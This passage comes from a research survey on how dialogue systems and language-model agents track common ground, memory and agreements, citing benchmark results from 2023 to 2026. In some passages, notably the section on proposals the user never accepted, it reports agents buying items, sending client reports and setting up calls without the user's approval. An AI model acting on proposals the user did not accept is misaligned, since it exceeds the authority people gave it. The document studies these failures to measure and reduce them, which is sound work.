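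Treating a group as having a single set of facts also causes a problem. After "yeah, I suppose", the system records that all three people accept the claim, although the third hasn't responded. Khebour and colleagues suggest adding separate banks for each speaker, which would show when only part of the group has accepted something. *TRACE* (2025) presents this kind of tracking running during the conversation.

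Everyone in the weights task can see the same blocks and scale. In *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026) instead gave three people different side views of a Lego structure and had them direct a fourth person, who built it. They found that current language models had difficulty tracking both how the build was progressing and what the group believed.

### Adding belief estimates to language models

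BEDA, which Li and colleagues published in December 2025, leaves a language model unchanged and adds a smaller network that estimates the partner's beliefs. One of its tests is MutualFriends, the game for which He and colleagues built DynoNet. The estimator takes a message, an attribute such as "major" and a value such as "Greek", and predicts whether the partner currently thinks the mutual friend has that value.

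To train the estimator, the researchers had two copies of GPT-3.5 play the game and output their beliefs about the mutual friend after each message. They made a false example for each true one by randomly changing the attribute or the value. The estimator classified 90.1% of held-out examples correctly. That figure may overstate how well it estimates beliefs, because a randomly chosen value is unlikely to appear in the message, so the estimator could often succeed by matching words.

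BEDA then restricts what the language model talks about. In a cooperative game, it selects facts that it estimates with high confidence to be both true and known to the partner. Followed strictly, this rule would stop players from telling each other anything new. In practice, BEDA's prompt includes the partner's estimated guess and instructs the model to check whether anyone on its own list fits, and to give all of a friend's attributes when describing one.

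The table shows success rates in games between two copies of the same model. In the "random estimates" version, the model received random beliefs instead of the estimator's predictions.

| Language model | No estimates | No estimates, step-by-step reasoning | Random estimates | BEDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.7% | 32.6% | 14.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4 | 75.0% | 77.9% | 75.1% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.8% | 62.2% | 33.3% | 70.4% |
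| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 33.3% | 29.8% | 15.9% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 55.7% | 62.3% | 41.1% | 64.1% |

Li and colleagues report an average gain of 9.3 points over the models without estimates. Most of it comes from GPT-3.5, which gained 30 points. The other four models gained an average of 4 points, though the smaller Qwen model did slightly worse with BEDA. GPT-3.5 also gained 22 points just from an instruction to reason step by step, so much of its improvement didn't require an estimate of the partner's beliefs.

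The random estimates are a useful control that the SPC experiments lacked. GPT-4o-mini's success rate was 37 points lower with random estimates than with BEDA's, so it was clearly using the information in its prompt. Random estimates made almost no difference to GPT-4, which may have relied on the conversation when the two conflicted, but accurate estimates still raised its success rate by 7.5 points. MindDial, an earlier system that Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2023, also estimated beliefs but put all of them into the prompt. It reached only 76.0% with GPT-4, and Li and colleagues conclude that a model needs both an estimate and guidance on how to use it.

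Some of the failures without BEDA had more to do with grounding status than with the partner's knowledge. In one game, a player proposed a friend who had studied microbiology, and the second player said there was no such friend on their list. The second player proposed a friend who had studied education and got the same answer. They then went back to the microbiologist and repeated the exchange. Li and colleagues report that belief estimates reduce such loops, but they didn't test a simple list of rejected candidates, which might do the same.

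BEDA's results exclude games in which a model broke the required output format, and no people took part. Its estimator learned about players' beliefs from GPT-3.5's reports of its own beliefs. People may reveal their guesses less directly, as the MutualFriends player did by asking about Columbia.

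## Language models that reread the whole conversation, 2023 to 2026

A language model that rereads the whole conversation doesn't have to select in advance what information to keep. By contrast, DynoNet blended all the mentions of Columbia into one vector, and the 2021 system for OneCommon reduced each message to four numbers per dot.

A transcript is only the first of Ann's four records. The model has to infer the other three (the referents, the partner's view and the agreements) from the transcript each time it writes a reply.

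### Whether a separate memory is still necessary

There is a good argument that it isn't. The earlier systems updated their memories in roughly the same way:

*M*ₜ = *f*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *u*ₜ, *v*)

Here *M*ₜ is the memory after message *t*, *u*ₜ is that message, *v* is the system's own view and *f* is the update rule. The memory depends on nothing else, so a model with the full transcript and the same view could in principle compute it. Updating the memory can lose information about the conversation but can't add any.

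Rereading also lets a transformer use later messages to revise its interpretation of an earlier one, whereas Traum's program and the 2021 OneCommon system had to interpret each message as it arrived. Some models seem to do this without an explicit belief state, since GPT-5 played Battleship about as well without one as with one.

The opposing argument is that a model may not work out everything it could from the conversation. GPT-4 won only 19% of its OneCommon games with a copy of itself, although those conversations fitted easily into its context. A model that reinterprets the conversation for each reply may also be inconsistent, taking Ben's "okay" as agreement in one reply and only as a sign of understanding in the next. An explicit record would commit the model to one interpretation, which a person could inspect and correct, but a wrong entry would also persist.

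Some transcripts are too long for the context window, but *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) points out that studies of grounding have generally used short histories that stay available to the model. Missing text therefore can't usually explain a model's failures in these studies.

### Replies that presume common ground

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 300 conversations from English lessons, emotional support and appeals for charity. For each message by the teacher, supporter or persuader, they had GPT-3.5 write its own version from the conversation up to that point. GPT-4 then labelled three kinds of grounding act in both sets of messages: requests for clarification, acknowledgements and follow-up questions. GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain such an act than the human ones.

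In one lesson, a student said she was the leader of her class, "like the president or mayor". The teacher checked what she meant by asking, "Oh, like a head girl?" Given the same words, GPT-3.5 congratulated her and wrote that this was a big responsibility, without checking what she meant.

Shaikh and colleagues attribute part of the difference to preference training, which teaches a model to give answers people prefer, but the evidence is mixed. In the emotional-support conversations, preference training reduced follow-up questions from 20% to 16% of messages in a version of the Mistral model, but acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%.

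Counting these acts measures attempts at grounding but doesn't show whether two people understood each other, and in this experiment nobody replied to what GPT-3.5 had written. Mohapatra and colleagues also labelled grounding acts in 2024, and separately tested how well language models establish common ground. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) counted grounding acts by both the person and the model. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) reviews such work and describes a study in which models initiated grounding far less often than people did, and early failures predicted poor performance later.

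### PhotoBook with vision-language models

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so it can play PhotoBook without a separate program to match descriptions with photographs. *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku in self-play. Each model played 50 games of three rounds, in which both players had to label three images as common or different. The researchers left out the last two rounds of the original game to limit context length.

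| Players | Average score out of 18 | Words per game | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 16.6 | 338 | 74 |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 |
| Two copies of GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 |
| Two copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 |

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, random guessing would score 9. People scored 7.6 points above that, GPT-4.1 scored 6.0 above it, and Claude 3.5 Haiku only 3.6, so the paper is generous in describing the models' accuracy as near-human.

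People wrote four or five words per turn, while GPT-4.1 wrote about 55 and often described its images at length before the other copy had replied. People's scores improved over the three rounds as they used fewer words and turns. GPT-4o-mini's scores also improved, but those of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell. The researchers suggest that the growing context may have made the task harder for these two models, although a whole game contained only about 800 words of conversation.

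People's CLIPScores, which measure how well a description matches its image, fell from round to round, as expected if they were replacing full descriptions with names like "the carrot lady". GPT-4o-mini's stayed about the same and Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose. Higher CLIPScores did not go with better results in the game, and people played best despite having the lowest scores.

The researchers measured whether players settled on shared names by counting the words that a player added or changed when describing an image again. This number fell for every model, but most steeply for people. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini were slower to settle on a vocabulary than Claude 3.5 Haiku, which came close to people on a second measure of vocabulary change. These measurements are incomplete because the program that extracted the models' descriptions found only about 55% of them.

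Among the models, the most successful was not the most human-like in conversation. GPT-4.1 had the best score but was slow to reuse words, while Claude 3.5 Haiku reused them more but had the worst score. GPT-4o-mini's conversations were the most like people's overall, and it came second. Three models are too few to establish a general relationship, though, and people did best on both counts.

A model's long descriptions are also weak evidence against common ground, because the model has no typing effort to save and little reason to be brief unless someone asks. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 in a revised prompt that shorter conversations would earn a higher score, its descriptions shortened more like people's do.

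### How copying an answer can look like agreement

A player could also score well in the games without understanding. Suppose one copy of GPT-4.1 reveals that its labels are "common, different, common". These labels refer to its own three images, in its own order, so the other copy can usually learn little from them about what to answer. But in 56 of the 150 rounds, the correct labels happened to be the same for both players, so a player could answer correctly by copying a partner who was right.

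GPT-4.1 scored 1.10 points higher, out of a possible 6, in rounds where the labels coincided than in rounds where they didn't. Given its overall average, that implies scores of about 5.7 and 4.6. For people, the difference was less than 0.1. The revised prompt, which also told GPT-4.1 not to reveal its guesses, reduced the model's difference to 0.26.

The 1.10 points show that GPT-4.1's answers depended on something other than which images the two players shared. They don't show how much its total benefited, because copying can also lower a score by causing mistakes when the correct labels differ. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) reports a related problem, that some vision-language models overestimate common ground in conversations where the participants have different information.

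There appear to be no published results on OneCommon or PhotoBook for the strongest models of late 2026. The scores of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku can't substitute for them, especially since changing the prompt alone removed much of GPT-4.1's copying.

### GPT-4.1 and people solving puzzles

Self-play can't show how a model deals with a person who uses words differently or asks it to explain itself. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1 by typing messages. In each pair, the helper saw a target pattern of four pieces, and the worker, who couldn't see it, had to build it from a set of 24. After a practice puzzle, each pair solved four more that used the same four pieces in different arrangements, so they could benefit from agreeing on names for the pieces.

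People worked in pairs, one as the helper and the other as the worker. In half of the pairs, the helper also received pictures of the worker's progress, and these pairs built the pattern correctly significantly more often. Neither group improved significantly over the four puzzles.

In earlier experiments, pairs of people who couldn't see each other's work compensated by talking more, but the pairs with GPT-4.1 used about the same number of words with or without the pictures, and made fewer clarifications and repairs without them. In one game, a person placed a piece and asked GPT-4.1 "is that right?" It replied that it could not see their progress and gave the next instruction instead of asking what they had built.

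People adapted to GPT-4.1's wording more than it adapted to theirs. GPT-4.1 kept repeating phrases such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" when a person would write "the checkerboard". It also used labels such as "ID 10", which it needed for the code that moved the pieces, and some people began to use those labels too. Poelitz and colleagues warn that repeated wording may be only a by-product of how a model generates text, even though it looks like a conceptual pact.

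Poelitz and colleagues report an exchange that resembles a failure of memory. A person had GPT-4.1 place a cream piece with horizontal lines and then told it to rotate the piece by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, GPT-4.1 placed the same piece without rotating it, and the person had to repeat the correction. They call this "forgetting", but they don't report whether the earlier puzzle was still in GPT-4.1's context.

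Even with a perfect transcript, a worker would have had to decide whether the correction applied to that piece in general or only to the first puzzle. The answer depends on the correction's grounding status, since the speakers may have accepted it only for that puzzle. A good worker might have checked by asking, "Rotated, like last time?"

The experiment did not pair people with each other, so its comparisons with human behaviour rely on earlier research. It also had only ten people for each combination of role and view. Poelitz and colleagues stress that other models, prompts or interfaces might give different results.

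### When agents don't share what they know

When a team of agents makes a bad decision, one agent may have failed to share a fact, or the others may have lost track of it after receiving it. Two 2026 studies help separate these failures by dividing information between language models.

In *MASBench*, Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model different parts of the evidence needed to answer a question. Both copies could read their whole conversation, which lasted at most ten turns. In one example, the question was which of two invented writers had won more awards. The first copy's documents listed three awards for Elara Vance, and the second copy's listed four for Rhys Calder. The first copy wrote that its documents showed no awards for Calder and answered "Elara Vance" before the second copy had said anything.

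No memory could have prevented this error, because the missing fact had never entered the conversation. The agent had assumed that because its own documents lacked the fact, everyone else's did too. Under a different set of rules, which required agents to label each line as a question, a reply or a final answer, it asked about Calder's awards and answered correctly.

These rules also told the agents to look for missing evidence, so the labels alone may not explain the improvement. The table gives average scores over 300 questions, where 100 means every answer had exactly the right words.

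| Model | Free conversation | Labelled messages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.1 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 43.4 | 49.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 50.9 | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Qwen-Plus | 55.8 | 59.2 |

The gains were modest, but the agents achieved them with 45% to 73% less text. The scores depend on more than how well the agents share facts. Of 40 poor results that Chu and colleagues inspected, 11 broke the required format and 16 left out part of the answer, which can happen even when an agent has all the facts.

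*LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate of how much dividing the information reduces performance. In its hardest task, three agents had to assign ten jobs among themselves. Each received information about its own limits, such as its available time, and about only part of the shared budget. They had to report their parts of the budget and add them up to find the total.

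The study compared this arrangement with one in which a single agent received all the information and decided alone, and another in which all three agents received everything and still discussed it. The best possible plan scores 100, and a plan that exceeds any limit scores zero.

| Model | Divided information, discussion | Full information, one agent | Full information, discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
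| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

The first and last columns both involve discussion, so the difference between them shows how many points each model lost by having to gather the information by talking. GPT-5.1 lost 15 points, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 34, GLM-4.7 lost 19 and GPT-4.1-mini lost 5. GPT-4.1-mini lost little partly because it planned badly even with full information. In a simpler task, where two agents chose a menu from numerical lists of ingredients and preferences, it scored 94.6 as a single agent with all the information and 12.1 when the information was divided. GPT-5.1 scored 96.7 and 95.6 in the same two conditions.

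That result is a good reason not to assume that stronger models share the weaknesses of small ones. But GPT-5.1 struggled when the guests' preferences came as partial descriptions in ordinary language, scoring 56.0 with divided information compared with 90.7 as a single agent.

The conversations lasted at most six rounds, so loss of the text probably didn't cause these gaps. Several kinds of mistake could have contributed, such as not mentioning a fact, misreading it or adding up the budget incorrectly. Wang and colleagues didn't test forgetting separately. They also turned off the models' internal thinking, which may have lowered the scores of models that normally reason before answering.

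Discussion also helped, since every model did better in the last column than in the middle one. In one failed plan, a single agent with full information calculated that a set of jobs would take seven hours when only six were available, then assigned them anyway. In a discussion of the same problem, an agent rejected a proposal that exceeded its limits. Waiting for a partner to accept a proposal can therefore catch reasoning mistakes as well as misunderstandings.

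A model may not use an explicit record it is given. Wang and colleagues also let the agents use a program that calculated the best plan from their current estimates. In the job-assignment task, the program's last plans for GPT-5.1 averaged 96.7, but GPT-5.1 never adopted one exactly, and its own final plans averaged 76.1.

### When agents lose track of what they shared

Chu and colleagues tested memory more directly with a scheduling task. Five agents, each with a private calendar, had five rounds to find 20 minutes when all of them were free. The researchers compared four versions of the system. The first was a basic version, and the second kept the history of the negotiation across rounds. The third also gave each agent a list of its free times and kept lists of proposed and rejected slots. The fourth added fixed stages in which the agents first compared broad periods, then proposed exact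 times, then voted.

| Model | Basic version | History kept across rounds | Lists added | Stages and votes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 1% | 2% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 17% | 27% | 36.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5% | 36.5% | 38% | 63% |
| Qwen-Plus | 13.5% | 39.5% | 40% | 63.5% |

Keeping the negotiation history raised success by 10 to 26 points for three of the four models. It's unclear how much text the basic version lacked, because Chu and colleagues describe its input as the recent dialogue in one place and the public conversation history in another.

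The stages and votes added another 23 to 40 points. They accounted for almost all of GPT-5-nano's improvement, so a lack of history can't have been its main problem. Part of the gain probably came from a better search, since the agents began with broad periods instead of guessing exact times.

With one set of calendars, the agents failed to agree on a meeting even though their shared memory listed a slot when everyone was free, the fourth day from 08:00 to 08:20, as a candidate. Four agents voted yes. The fifth wrote only "Day 4 08:00-08:20", without saying whether it accepted, so the system kept the slot as pending until the rounds ran out. In the version with formal votes, all five agents voted for the same slot in the third round and the meeting was settled.

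The memory had recorded the proposal correctly, and it fit the fifth agent's calendar. But the group never got a clear acceptance, and no agent noticed and asked for one.

Another of Chu and colleagues' tasks shows why a record may also need to mark when something has stopped being true. Agents carried resources across a grid to warehouses, and one received a message that a nearby warehouse had room for sand. When it arrived, its own view showed no remaining capacity for sand. The agent attributed this to "a sync lag", trusted the earlier message and tried unsuccessfully to deposit four units.

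## Stored memories in language-model agents: keeping referents and agreements, 2026

The agent that carried sand to a full warehouse acted on an old message instead of what it could see. Such mistakes are harder to catch when an assistant has talked with the same person for months. The full conversation may no longer fit in its context window, so it has to rely on the notes it saved at the time.

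### Writing, retrieving and acting

An agent whose history has outgrown its context works in a cycle. After an exchange, it writes something to a store outside the language model. When a new request arrives, it retrieves a few entries from the store, and the model acts on the request and those entries. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, expresses this in two equations:

*a*ₜ = π(*x*ₜ, R(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ), *g*ₜ)

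*M*ₜ₊₁ = U(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

R searches the store *M* for entries relevant to the input *x*, and the model π chooses an action *a* based on the input, those entries and its goals *g*. U then updates the store using the input, the action, any feedback *o* and any reward *r*.

The second equation has the same form as the 2021 OneCommon memory, which computed each dot's new vector from its old vector and the latest message. But an agent's store is usually text and can keep growing, and a language model often selects what to write. The agent also acts on only the part of the store it retrieves, whereas the OneCommon system had access to all seven vectors on every turn.

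In the Mem0 system, for example, a language model extracts facts from each new exchange and compares them with similar entries already in the store. It then adds, updates or deletes an entry, or leaves the store unchanged. If a user who lives in Paris mentions moving to Lyon, Mem0 should replace the old city with the new one, and a later request for a dentist should retrieve "Lyon". This can go wrong if the model doesn't record the move, if the search doesn't find the entry, or if the model doesn't use the entry when it acts. Du points out that one bad entry can affect many later steps, because an agent's actions also determine what it writes next.

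### Summaries, excerpts, graphs and images

A summary is the simplest thing to store, but it loses detail each time a model condenses it. Du gives the example of a first-day instruction never to call the production database directly. It may survive the first summary but be gone by the third, because a rare remark looks unimportant until it is needed.

A system can instead keep the transcript, cut it into short excerpts, and retrieve the ones that best match the current request. This preserves the exact words, but the best match isn't always the most useful excerpt. If a user asks "Why did that crash?", the system needs the crash log from an earlier session, which may not resemble the question.

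An entity graph links people, places and objects, much as DynoNet's graph linked friends and schools. A system can follow the links from a phone to the shop that sold it, and then to the church next door. But the system has to resolve references as it writes to the graph. If a speaker mentions "the park next to the restaurant" and later "duck park", it must determine whether these are one node or two.

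The fourth option is to draw what the speakers describe. An image must place each object somewhere, so it can keep two similar rooms distinct where a summary might merge them, but it is a poor way to store negation or doubt.

All four can also lose an entry's history. *Voice Agents* (2026) uses the term "provenance loss" for cases where summarising or merging obscures who said something, when they said it, or whether they later corrected it.

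Processing a conversation before storing it can make later answers less accurate. In *Beyond the Context Window* (2026), Mem0 condensed conversations of about 101,600 tokens into facts totalling 2,909 tokens on average. GPT-5-mini answered questions about two sets of long conversations using either these facts or the full text. Its accuracy was higher with the full text, by 35 points on one set and 33 points on the other.

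Simple retrieval can outperform more complex memory systems. In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut conversations into passages of 256 tokens, retrieved the 128 passages closest to each question and had a second model pick the best 15. This beat every memory system they compared it with in six of seven combinations of benchmark and language model, though by at most 5.5 points. Adding a step that extracted facts lowered the average score on one benchmark from 48% to 29%. Adding summaries or graph links instead lowered it to about 43%.

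Bao and colleagues also used the correct answers to help search each system's complete store, to rule out poor search as the cause of low scores. The systems that had kept the original words came closest to the score obtained from the relevant original conversations. When writing to memory, the others seem to have lost information that no later search could recover.

### IndiRef: finding an object again

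The questions in most of those benchmarks are about facts that somebody stated. *Frame of Reference* (Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can still find an object that two people talked about earlier when a question identifies it indirectly. Its benchmark, IndiRef, has 400 questions about dialogues from two games. In Meetup, two players move through a grid of rooms and describe what they see until they are in the same room. In Spot the Difference, two people compare slightly different pictures by talking. Neither player can see the other's view, and the model receives only their words.

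The questions identify objects in four ways, with 100 questions of each kind:

- By time, such as the number of clouds in "my last image".
- By place, such as the colours of the animals directly above the octopuses.
- By attribute, such as the material of the chair in the basement with the white staircase.
- By inference from something a player implied.

In one dialogue, both players are in children's rooms, and A asks B, "blue comforter and teddy bear?" B answers "nope". The question implies that A's room has a teddy bear. When A later asks whether the room A had visited had a teddy bear, the correct answer is yes, but models tend to say no because "nope" follows the only mention of the bear. The question about Columbia in the mutual-friend game had the same kind of implication.

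Each question comes from one player, and the model has to answer as the other. Questions about "my room" and "your room" therefore have different answers, and the model can answer them correctly only if it has kept track of what each player saw.

Mohapatra and colleagues gave 40 of the questions to two volunteers each and report a human accuracy of 87.5%, which is the share of questions that both volunteers got right. One of the two was right on each of the others, so about 94% of the individual answers must have been correct.

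The language models did far worse, and storage can't be the problem, because they were given the full dialogue. Another model judged their answers and agreed with human judges on 36 of 40 sample answers. Averaged over the four kinds of question, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters scored 42.5% on Meetup and 22% on Spot the Difference. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion scored 33.5% and 30.5%. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, was the best on Meetup's inference questions, with 40%, but averaged only 37.5% on Meetup and 24% on Spot the Difference. The models often mixed up the two speakers' views.

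### What each stored form kept

Mohapatra and colleagues then removed the full dialogue and had Llama 3.1 8B answer from a stored version. They tried summaries, excerpts and an entity graph. Each excerpt was seven utterances long, and the system retrieved three for each question, either by similarity of meaning or by shared words. The graph gave each object an identifier and recorded its properties, its relations to other objects and who had mentioned it. It also included a log of events.

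| What the model received | Meetup, all questions | Meetup, place | Spot the Difference, all questions | Spot the Difference, place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 33.5% | 38% | 30.5% | 32% |
| Summary | 24% | 26% | 17.5% | 16% |
| Excerpts, matched by meaning | 14.5% | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| Excerpts, matched by shared words | 21% | 16% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Entity graph | 30.5% | 34% | 16.5% | 14% |

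The excerpts failed completely on questions about place in Spot the Difference. A more lenient measure, which only required a keyword in the answer, gave 4% and 0%. The octopus question illustrates a possible reason. One player says that the two sharks are "both blue and gray", and the players then discuss which way the sharks face and how many fins they have. More than ten short utterances later, the same player mentions octopuses below the sharks. No excerpt of seven utterances contains both the colours and the octopuses. The question mentions octopuses but not sharks, so a search is likely to find the passage about octopuses and miss the one about colours.

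Bao and colleagues got good results from excerpts, but their system retrieved much more text. Its fifteen passages of 256 tokens would probably cover most of an IndiRef dialogue. The Spot the Difference dialogues average about 91 utterances, many only a word or two long, so three excerpts of seven utterances cover less than a quarter of one. Bao and colleagues' system also scored 12 points lower when it retrieved only one passage. The IndiRef results therefore show a weakness of short excerpts more than of keeping the original words.

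The entity graph almost matched the full dialogue on Meetup. On Spot the Difference, it often merged the two players' nearly identical pictures into one. Some of the graph's success may come from the search method, since the system split each question into several searches of the graph but ran only one search of the excerpts. A graph can even work better than the full dialogue for a model that handles long text badly. Gemma 2 9B scored 26.5% on Spot the Difference with the graph and 15.5% with the full dialogue.

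### Rewarding a memory for correct answers

Llama 3.1 8B gave much better answers when Mohapatra and colleagues added worked examples to its prompt and told it to keep the two speakers' observations separate. Its score with the full dialogue rose to 50.5% on Meetup and 47.5% on Spot the Difference.

They got slightly better results from reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded outputs more likely. They generated about 600 questions from artificial dialogues and rewarded the model for correct answers. After this training, the model scored 52% on Meetup and 49% on Spot the Difference without the worked examples, although the artificial dialogues resembled only Meetup.

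They also tried to train the memory itself. The model wrote an entity graph, other components used it to answer a question, and the model received a reward if the answer was correct. This made the graph worse, and the score fell from 30.5% to 21% on Meetup and from 16.5% to 12% on Spot the Difference. When the model could store the dialogue in any form, it wrote generic summaries and scored about 4% on both.

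Mohapatra and colleagues blame the reward, because the writer was sometimes rewarded for a poor record when a later component guessed the answer, and penalised for a good one when a later component misused it. Correct answers therefore made a poor training signal. They are also weak evidence of a good memory, for much the same reason that winning a round of OneCommon is weak evidence of common ground.

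### Drawing the conversation

Some of the same researchers then tried images. Mohapatra, Romary and colleagues (2026), in *Using Machine Mental Imagery for Representing Common Ground in Situated Dialogue*, describe a system that sketches the rooms in a Meetup dialogue as the players talk about them. It has three parts:

1. The Observer reads each utterance and decides whether to start a new picture, change the current one or skip the utterance. It saves information that is hard to draw, such as a denial, as text.
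2. The Constructor generates three versions of the picture, checks each against a list of facts from the dialogue and keeps the most accurate one.
3. The Linker records relations between pictures, for example that one room is north of another.

The pictures are plain sketches, because a realistic one would have to include details nobody had mentioned. A black outline marks an object whose existence and position are both confirmed. Red means the object is confirmed but its position isn't, and blue marks an assumption. The system keeps a separate series of pictures for each player and draws both series from the point of view of the player who will have to answer. To answer a question, it retrieves pictures along with their notes and links, and a vision-language model reasons over them.

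The researchers compared this with a version that described each room in writing instead of drawing it, and with one that did both. They used the 200 Meetup questions from IndiRef, 50 of each kind.

| What the model received | Time | Place | Attribute | Inference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 18% | 10% | 20% | 24% | 18% |
| Descriptions | 42% | 26% | 44% | 46% | 39.5% |
| Images | 50% | 24% | 44% | 58% | 44% |
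| Images and descriptions | 58% | 44% | 64% | 52% | 54.5% |

Images helped most with questions that required an inference. In one dialogue, the players were in different basements and one asked, "Has a white staircase?", implying that their own had one. The other said no. When the system used written descriptions, it processed that answer as a correction and replaced the first player's staircase with the second's, so it later answered "brown". When it used images, it drew a white staircase in the first player's picture, kept it there, and answered correctly. The researchers attribute this to having separate pictures for the two players. But the version with descriptions also kept the players' information separate, so having to draw a particular staircase may have mattered more.

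Images beat descriptions by only 4.5 points, which could be due to chance with 200 questions. Using both beat descriptions alone by 15 points, which is much less likely to be due to chance. Many of the questions about place required moving from one room to another, and the Linker often failed to record the necessary connection. Written descriptions sometimes mentioned that a player had gone north, which helped make up for the missing connections.

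The full-dialogue score of 18% probably makes stored memories look better than they are. The vision-language model was poor at reading long transcripts, and QwQ-32B scored 37.5% on the same questions from the text alone. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, reached 50.5% by rereading the dialogue with worked examples in its prompt. The two studies used different models to judge the answers, so small differences between their scores mean little. There is no clear evidence yet that drawing a conversation works better than rereading it with good instructions.

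Both forms also missed things that people convey indirectly. One player asked the other about a wall, "It's not yellow?", which implied that the asker's own wall was yellow. The Observer skipped this, and neither form could answer a later question about the colour.

The coloured outlines show how certain the system is about what is in a room, but not whether the other player has accepted anything. No IndiRef question depends on the other player's acceptance.

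### Proposals that the user never accepted

An assistant that can send messages or spend money needs to track which of its proposals the user accepted. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* introduces the term "Grounding Awareness" for the ability to do this and act accordingly. The study tests this ability in 160 scenarios spread over simulated conversations lasting two to five months.

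In one scenario, a user says she is free to attend a friend's open house. The assistant accepts the invitation for her and adds that from now on it will accept invitations whenever her calendar is free. Her reaction differs between versions of the conversation:

- She accepts, telling it to make that the default.
- She ignores the proposal and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans.
- She accepts, but only for friends from her painting class.
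- She accepts, then changes her mind in a later session and wants it to ask before replying.
- In a control version, the assistant never makes the proposal.

This gives 800 tests. Months later, she mentions that a colleague has invited her to birthday drinks on an evening when she is free. The assistant should reply directly if she accepted the general rule, but ask first if she ignored it or limited it to her painting class.

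The main measure, Sensitivity, compares pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the user accepted or ignored a proposal. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts when the proposal was accepted and asks when it was ignored, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores zero. A second measure, Contextual Selectivity, does the same for requests inside and outside a limit the user set. "False common ground" is the share of ignored proposals that the agent carries out.

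The researchers tested four memory systems with four inexpensive models: GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Flash. They also checked how often the user's reaction could be recovered from the memories each system stored and from those it retrieved for the later request.

| Memory | Sensitivity, range over the four models | Reaction recoverable from the store | Reaction recoverable after retrieval |
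|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.03–0.14 | 81% | 81% |
| Mem0 | 0.03–0.13 | 24% | 14% |
| A-Mem | 0.00–0.10 | 94% | 0% |
| MemOS | 0.03–0.23 | 63% | 56% |
| LangMem | 0.06–0.23 | 14% | 14% |

No memory system scored above 0.23, while an agent that tossed a coin each time to decide whether to act or ask would average 0.25. Remembering facts well did not help much. With Qwen, MemOS scored 0.75 on a test of keeping a user's information up to date but had a Sensitivity of 0.11.

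### Where the user's answer gets lost

The systems failed at different stages. LangMem often left out the user's reaction when it wrote a memory. In one case, an assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors, and the user changed the subject to a passport. LangMem stored that the user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks", and all four models later bought an author-narrated audiobook without asking the user. Qwen's output gave the user's preference as the reason.

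A-Mem stored the reaction almost every time but never retrieved it. A reply such as "Perfect, make that the default going forward" doesn't mention invitations, so a search for invitations doesn't find it. The referent memory of 2021 had a similar problem with "yes me too", which didn't mention any dot.

Models also made errors when they had the full history, and in 71% of those errors the model acted wrongly despite having the evidence. In one conversation, an assistant proposed sending market reports to clients without approval, and the user ignored the proposal and asked about a basketball game. All four models later sent a report without asking.

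The models also applied accepted proposals too widely. One user agreed to video calls "for calls with Leah only". Given the full history, all four models correctly set up a video call with Leah, but three also set one up with the user's editor. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes a related error, in which an agent used one user's preference for quick decisions to advise a whole group on how to decide.

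A more complete memory can increase false common ground. Adding the text of the assistant's proposals to what Qwen received from Mem0 raised false common ground from 0.26 to 0.53. Also adding whether the user had accepted each proposal lowered it to 0.29. Without that information, Qwen apparently treated the proposals as instructions.

In a separate experiment, they replaced the stored memory with a perfect list of the assistant's proposals. Qwen's Sensitivity was 0.09 with the list alone and 0.34 when the list also recorded acceptance. DeepSeek's rose from 0.07 to 0.41, while Gemini's stayed near zero. Letting DeepSeek reason before answering made little difference with the list alone, but raised Sensitivity from 0.43 to 0.73 when acceptance was recorded. Stronger models may therefore do much better, at least when the record contains the information they need. Neither this study nor the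 two on IndiRef tested the strongest models of 2026.

Two complete personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, did not store every proposal in their memories, but of the ignored proposals they did store, they wrongly recorded 86% to 100% as confirmed information or as facts about the user. In Hermes with Qwen, turning the memory on increased false common ground by 14 points and reduced unnecessary requests for confirmation by 24 points. The memory was therefore useful to people who had accepted a proposal but risky for those who hadn't.

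### A ledger of agreements

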